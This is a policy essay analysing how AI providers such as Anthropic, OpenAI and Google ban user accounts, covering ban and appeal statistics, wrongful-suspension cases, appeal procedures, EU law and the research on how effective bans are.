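OpenAI and Anthropic are still entitled to close a distiller's accounts, particularly when it has used false names or stolen cards. Most of the evidence is in their own logs, and refusing to supply a competitor is an ordinary business decision. Enforcing the ban against people like Ben, who took the outputs from a public website, is much harder to justify, since he deceived nobody and may never have agreed to the terms.

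Henderson and Lemley would leave it to legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful enough to forbid. Legislatures can also use private contracts to enforce their rules. California requires providers to include hidden labels in AI-generated content and to require by contract that companies licensing their systems preserve the labelling. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Because elected lawmakers chose the purpose of this contract term, it is easier to trust than one a company wrote to restrain its rivals.

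OpenAI could also make its own rule more credible. It already grants exceptions case by case and says it considers an applicant's safeguards. If it published the standard those safeguards must meet, how many applications it refused, and why, outsiders could check whether it was refusing applicants for safety reasons or because they were competitors.

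## Account terminations: numbers, mistakes and appeals

Providers usually close rule-breakers' accounts and rarely take them to court. Courts could review only a tiny share of these closures. Anthropic alone closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months.

### What the providers publish

Anthropic appears to be the only one of the four large American providers that publishes a worldwide count of bans and appeals. The series starts with *Platform Security* (2025), which covers the second half of 2024. In the table, an appeal counts as upheld if the provider lifted the ban.

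| Provider and period | Accounts banned | Reasons | Appeals filed | Appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Not disclosed | 36,000 (3.3% of bans) | 1,500 (4.2% of appeals) |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Not disclosed | 35,000 (5.1%) | About 1,000 (2.9%) |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Not disclosed | 52,000 (3.6%) | 1,700 (3.3%) |
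| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Not disclosed | 398,000 (3.5%) | 42,000 (10.6%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No worldwide total | EU data only | EU data only | EU data only |
| Google (Gemini), 2025–2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft (Copilot), 2025–2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

OpenAI publishes counts of government requests and child-safety reports on its transparency page, but not of bans or appeals. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* accompanies data files on enforcement in the European Union, sorted by type of violation and by how the company detected it. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions in these files, and one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, so the totals do not equal the number of people who lost their accounts.

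The figure of 11.4 million is hard to interpret without the reasons for the terminations. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for termination, which are repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location. The total would therefore count a person in Hong Kong, an unsupported location, who wanted help with a CV the same as a gang that wrote phishing emails. The distillation campaigns probably explain part of the rise, but the roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese labs in February would make up only 0.2 per cent of the 11.4 million.

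None of the four companies reports how many bans rested on off-platform evidence. The EU's reporting format separates actions that follow an outside complaint from those a company takes on its own initiative, but this doesn't show whether the evidence came from outside the platform. A complaint may concern something on the service itself, such as a custom version of ChatGPT, and an OpenAI investigator who finds a user's text on a propaganda site is acting on the company's own initiative.

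### Why the appeal figures don't give an error rate

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received about 35 appeals for every 1,000 bans and lifted the ban in nearly four of those 35 cases. If every mistake led to a successful appeal, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes. If users who did not appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, it made about 1.2 million.

Neither assumption is realistic. A spammer with a thousand automated accounts has little reason to appeal, and a wrongly banned student may just sign up with a competitor. Suppose 10 million of the banned accounts were fake and 1.4 million belonged to real people, and Anthropic banned 140,000 of those people by mistake. If 30 per cent of the 140,000 appealed and all of them won, that would produce the 42,000 successful appeals that Anthropic reported. Its error rate would then be about 1 per cent for all bans but 10 per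 cent for bans on real people, and a customer who wants to know her own risk needs the second rate.

The share of appeals upheld also depends on the reviewers. If they see the same logs and automated score that were used in the original decision, they may repeat the mistake, and the ban counts as correct. They may also lift a deserved ban to give someone a second chance. When a company discovers a fault and restores thousands of accounts at once, those mistakes may never be counted in the appeals.

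The share of appeals that users won roughly tripled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. From the published figures, the cause could be less accurate detection by Anthropic or more careful reviewers. Wrongful bans are routine, since the company reversed about 230 a day.

Future figures will be even harder to interpret. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has needed only to suspect a violation before it acts. A reviewer could now reject a harmless user's appeal because the suspicion was reasonable, so the number of successful appeals could fall even if no fewer innocent people lose their accounts.

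Anthropic could get a much better estimate of how many bans are mistaken by asking independent reviewers to re-examine 2,000 bans picked at random, without telling them the original reasons. If they found 40 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 1.5 and 2.7 per cent. Bans based on outside evidence would need their own sample, because a general one might contain very few of them.

### Two companies locked out of Claude

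In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Business Today's *“Never put all your eggs in one basket,” fintech CTO warns* (2026) quotes Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina: "We simply got an email, and that was it, goodbye Claude." According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic cited policy violations but did not say which terms Belo had broken.

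Molina complained on X, and his post spread widely among developers. Anthropic restored the accounts after 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably by an automated system, and that nobody could tell whether the publicity had sped up the restoration. Other users replied that they had been filling in the same appeal form for months without result. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) classifies the case as an AI incident, but the entry is itself AI-generated and adds little independent evidence. The activity that the system had mistaken for a violation never became public.

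A few days later, the same thing apparently happened to an agricultural technology company. The evidence is weaker because it comes from an anonymous employee, alpinisme, in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. The employee first reported about 70 suspended users, then corrected the number to 110. Each user received a personal email with a link to an appeal form, so the employee at first looked for something they had personally done wrong. Staff wondered whether discussing fertiliser or GPS satellites had alarmed Anthropic, and they had heard nothing after a day and a half.

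Meanwhile, the company's software could still call Claude through the programming interface, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill for that access. The administrators couldn't check the usage or the bill because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. It is more likely that nobody at Anthropic had looked at the customer as a whole than that Anthropic feared the company was dangerous, because the programming interface was the route that could handle the most requests and Anthropic had left it open.

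An employer can question and discipline its staff, but Anthropic can't. If one employee's conversation raises a suspicion, Anthropic could suspend that account and tell the administrator why. Suspending everyone makes sense only if the whole company seems to be a front, as with the invented research centre in Latin America. Otherwise, a disgruntled employee could get 109 colleagues suspended by asking a few forbidden questions, as the anonymous employee pointed out.

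### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions

OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that an issue on 5 June 2026 "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended." Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the status page's timeline, shows that the incident lasted 16 hours and 50 minutes. OpenAI marked it as resolved in the afternoon, found more affected users that evening, and finished restoring access the next morning. It did not give a cause or say how many accounts were affected.

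Some people may have made their position worse by appealing quickly. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) described waking up to a ban and appealing before OpenAI had told everyone to wait. OpenAI rejected the appeal. Its support staff then wrote that they could not reopen a final decision but understood the frustration, "especially if your appeal was reviewed before a broader fix was in place".

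An OpenAI employee gave a different version on the forum, writing that Madbaron was banned a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. If so, the ban may have been correct. Outsiders can't tell which version is right, because OpenAI never publicly named the rule Madbaron was accused of breaking. Either way, a provider should reopen a final decision if it later finds a fault in the system behind it.

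Three weeks later, OpenAI's abuse and fraud systems wrongly throttled some accounts on Codex, the company's coding agent, according to Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4954* (2026). That incident lasted three days, much longer than the one on 5 June, but slowing an account usually does less damage than closing it.

More complaints followed from 7 November. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a report on a Chinese business news site, described sudden deactivations, including those of subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI published neither a total nor an explanation. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) collected some of the stories. One user, who belonged to an OpenAI access programme for cybersecurity specialists and protected the account with a physical security key, suspected that logging in through VPN servers in different countries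 had caused the ban. Security work could also have triggered it, but nothing confirms either guess. Another customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a detailed second appeal in about a minute, too fast for a person to have read it.

People with a grievance are the most likely to post on a forum, and some of them may have broken the rules. But Google has made similar mistakes with developers. On its developer forum, vrbarros asked in *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist* whether multitasking in a coding tool had looked like bot activity. A reply announced a "system-wide automated unban" for all affected accounts. Google could reverse those bans in bulk, without waiting for each developer to prove their innocence.

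### Notice, reasons and review

The table compares what three of the companies promise in their published procedures.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | By email in the cases above | It "may notify" the user | In the product, by email or both |
| Reasons | No firm promise | It "may" give details and reasons | No firm promise |
| How to appeal | A form that requires logging in with the banned account | By email or through support | A link in the notice |
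| Human review of appeals | The safeguards team "can" investigate further | Not promised | Not promised |
| Deadline for an answer | None | None | None |
| Reach of the penalty | The account, and sometimes the whole organisation | The account, and possibly the person's other accounts | Generative AI tools, the wider Google account or both |

Under its procedure, OpenAI may notify the user, reassess the decision and act against people who misuse the complaints process. It firmly promises only to reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. Twitch doesn't promise to notify users either, but it does commit to a standard of proof.

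Google's penalty can reach furthest. Google warns that repeated violations of its generative AI rules may lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, which can hold years of email, photographs and documents. Microsoft's general services agreement likewise lets it close a Microsoft account, which cuts off the person's Outlook mail and stored files. Google has a reasonable case for restricting the whole account of a fraudster who writes his messages with Gemini and sends them from Gmail, because he is misusing both services. Its case is much weaker against someone who keeps asking Gemini for forbidden images but uses Gmail only to write to her doctor. Losing Gmail could also make it harder for her to appeal, because the appeal link may be in her inbox.

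Anthropic says people with individual plans can still log in after a ban to export or delete their data. It doesn't say the same for company plans, so this might not have helped Belo. OpenAI warns that users can't export their data while logged out, according to VPNLab.io. Banned users can't log in, so they can't export their data.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some banned users stronger rights than these procedures do. Under Article 17, a hosting service that closes an account because of something the user supplied must state the facts it relied on, the law or contract term it applied, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. This requirement does not apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content.

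Article 20 adds duties for online platforms, meaning hosting services that spread users' content to the public. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, which cannot be purely automated. A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21, though its decision isn't binding. Small companies are generally exempt.

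These rules suit a person who publishes a custom version of ChatGPT in OpenAI's catalogue, but they fit a private conversation badly because nobody else sees it and the model writes half of it. OpenAI still includes ordinary ChatGPT in its reporting under the Act, and says users can challenge "certain" decisions through an internal complaint.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation concerns ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU, and leaves the status of ordinary chat open. The extra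 duties don't give banned users a new right of appeal, but they let approved researchers request data on systemic risks, and a researcher could use that right to ask how often OpenAI bans the wrong people.

The Act has a gap in off-platform cases. Articles 17 and 20 cover decisions based on information that the user provided. If OpenAI closed an account because a newspaper had linked the account holder to a fraud, the company could argue that it had acted on the newspaper's information and did not have to give her reasons. If that argument succeeded, she would have fewer rights than a user whose account was closed for typing something forbidden.

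EU data protection law may fill part of the gap. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people can generally object to a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. Even where the law permits such a decision for a contract, they can ask for human review. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the rule to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud with too little human involvement. Losing a ChatGPT account might be serious enough for the rule to cover a freelancer whose income depends on it, but probably not a casual user.

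### What bans achieve

The best research on bans comes from social media. In a 2017 study, Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues examined Reddit's closure of two hateful forums in 2015, one that mocked fat people and another that was openly racist. They identified words typical of the two forums, then compared the forums' members with similar users of forums that Reddit had left open. Members of the closed forums were more likely to stop using Reddit than the similar users were. Those who stayed cut their use of hateful language by at least 80 per cent, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

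The study measured behaviour on Reddit only, and the users who left may have caused problems on other sites. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two Reddit communities, supporters of Donald Trump and "incels" (men who resent their lack of sexual partners), to websites the communities had set up for themselves. They reported in 2021 that both communities posted less and had fewer active users and newcomers after the move, but that the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before. Similarly, another 2021 study, by Shiza Ali and colleagues, found that people who joined the social network Gab after Twitter or Reddit had suspended them posted more often and more toxically, but to a smaller potential audience.

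A larger case also suggests that removing accounts can affect users who keep theirs. Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Stefan McCabe and colleagues (2024) tracked more than 500,000 Twitter users and found that links to unreliable sites became less common afterwards, including among remaining users who had followed the removed accounts. The researchers could not separate the effect of the bans from that of other changes that month, including other users' decisions to leave.

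These results only weakly support banning people from chatbots. Most of the benefit on social media came from taking away an audience, which ChatGPT doesn't provide. A propagandist banned from ChatGPT loses a convenient tool for writing and translating but keeps his Telegram channel and followers. No published study has measured how much less banned propagandists produce or how quickly they replace ChatGPT.

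### Returning under another account

The evidence that banned users return to AI services is anecdotal. OpenAI has recognised propaganda operations that it had banned before, and it missed the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case. No provider has published the share of banned users who come back. The public cases are also unrepresentative, because investigators can't describe returning users they failed to recognise.

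Return rates affect who bears the penalty. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people, of whom 950 are offenders and 50 are innocent. If 800 of the offenders open new accounts within a week and the innocent users obey the ban, the provider has kept out 150 offenders and 50 innocent people. That is three offenders for every innocent person, down from 19 when the bans were imposed.

Catching more of the people who return would improve that ratio, but it also produces mistakes. VPNLab.io describes a subscriber whose account OpenAI had closed over an alleged link to a banned one. The subscriber said they had no other account, and OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. Two sisters who share a computer could look like one person with two accounts. If one sister is banned, the provider should ask the other to verify who she is before deciding whether to ban her.

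### When work depends on the account

A wrongful ban does more harm as people move more of their work onto a service. A customer who used ChatGPT in 2023 to polish an occasional email could have switched to another chatbot in minutes. By July 2026, the user who posted *Account Deactivated* (2026) on OpenAI's forum had built more than 30 custom versions of ChatGPT and over 15 agents for daily business. The user says OpenAI deactivated the account on 9 July without a clear explanation. A competitor's chatbot could not have replaced those tools immediately. Belo's staff lost their integrations and conversation histories as well as access to the model.

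Customers can reduce the damage by using several providers, as Molina advised after the Belo ban. This is sensible for a company with engineers, but a lot of extra work for a freelancer, who would have to build everything twice. Using several providers also helps with interruptions unrelated to the customer's conduct. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off everyone's access to two new models after a White House directive barred foreign nationals from using them, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the security and technology industries.

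When the provider has no reason to fear immediate danger, it can prevent much of the harm more easily by giving a week's notice, or by blocking new requests while letting the customer retrieve files and instructions. Someone running a phishing campaign should not get a week's notice, but giving it to a bookkeeper whom an automated system suspects of sharing a password would put almost no one at risk.

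Off-platform evidence makes a mistaken ban harder to contest. A user banned over a prompt can usually reread it, if the provider tells her which one, and explain, for example, that she was asking about poison for a detective novel. Suppose OpenAI instead finds her translation on a propaganda website and concludes that she works for the people who run it. She may never have seen the site. She would have to prove that she didn't know what her client would do with the text, and the best evidence would be the client's records, which she can't obtain.

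The provider may also have reasons to keep its evidence from her. A tip may have come from another company in confidence, and explaining how investigators matched the text could help real propagandists avoid detection. But she can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. OpenAI could tell her that a translation she made in March had appeared on a named website without revealing how it found the text. She could then send the client's invoice and emails, and someone other than the original investigator could read them. If OpenAI can't disclose even that much, it should use a milder measure than a permanent ban, unless leaving the account open would put someone in danger.
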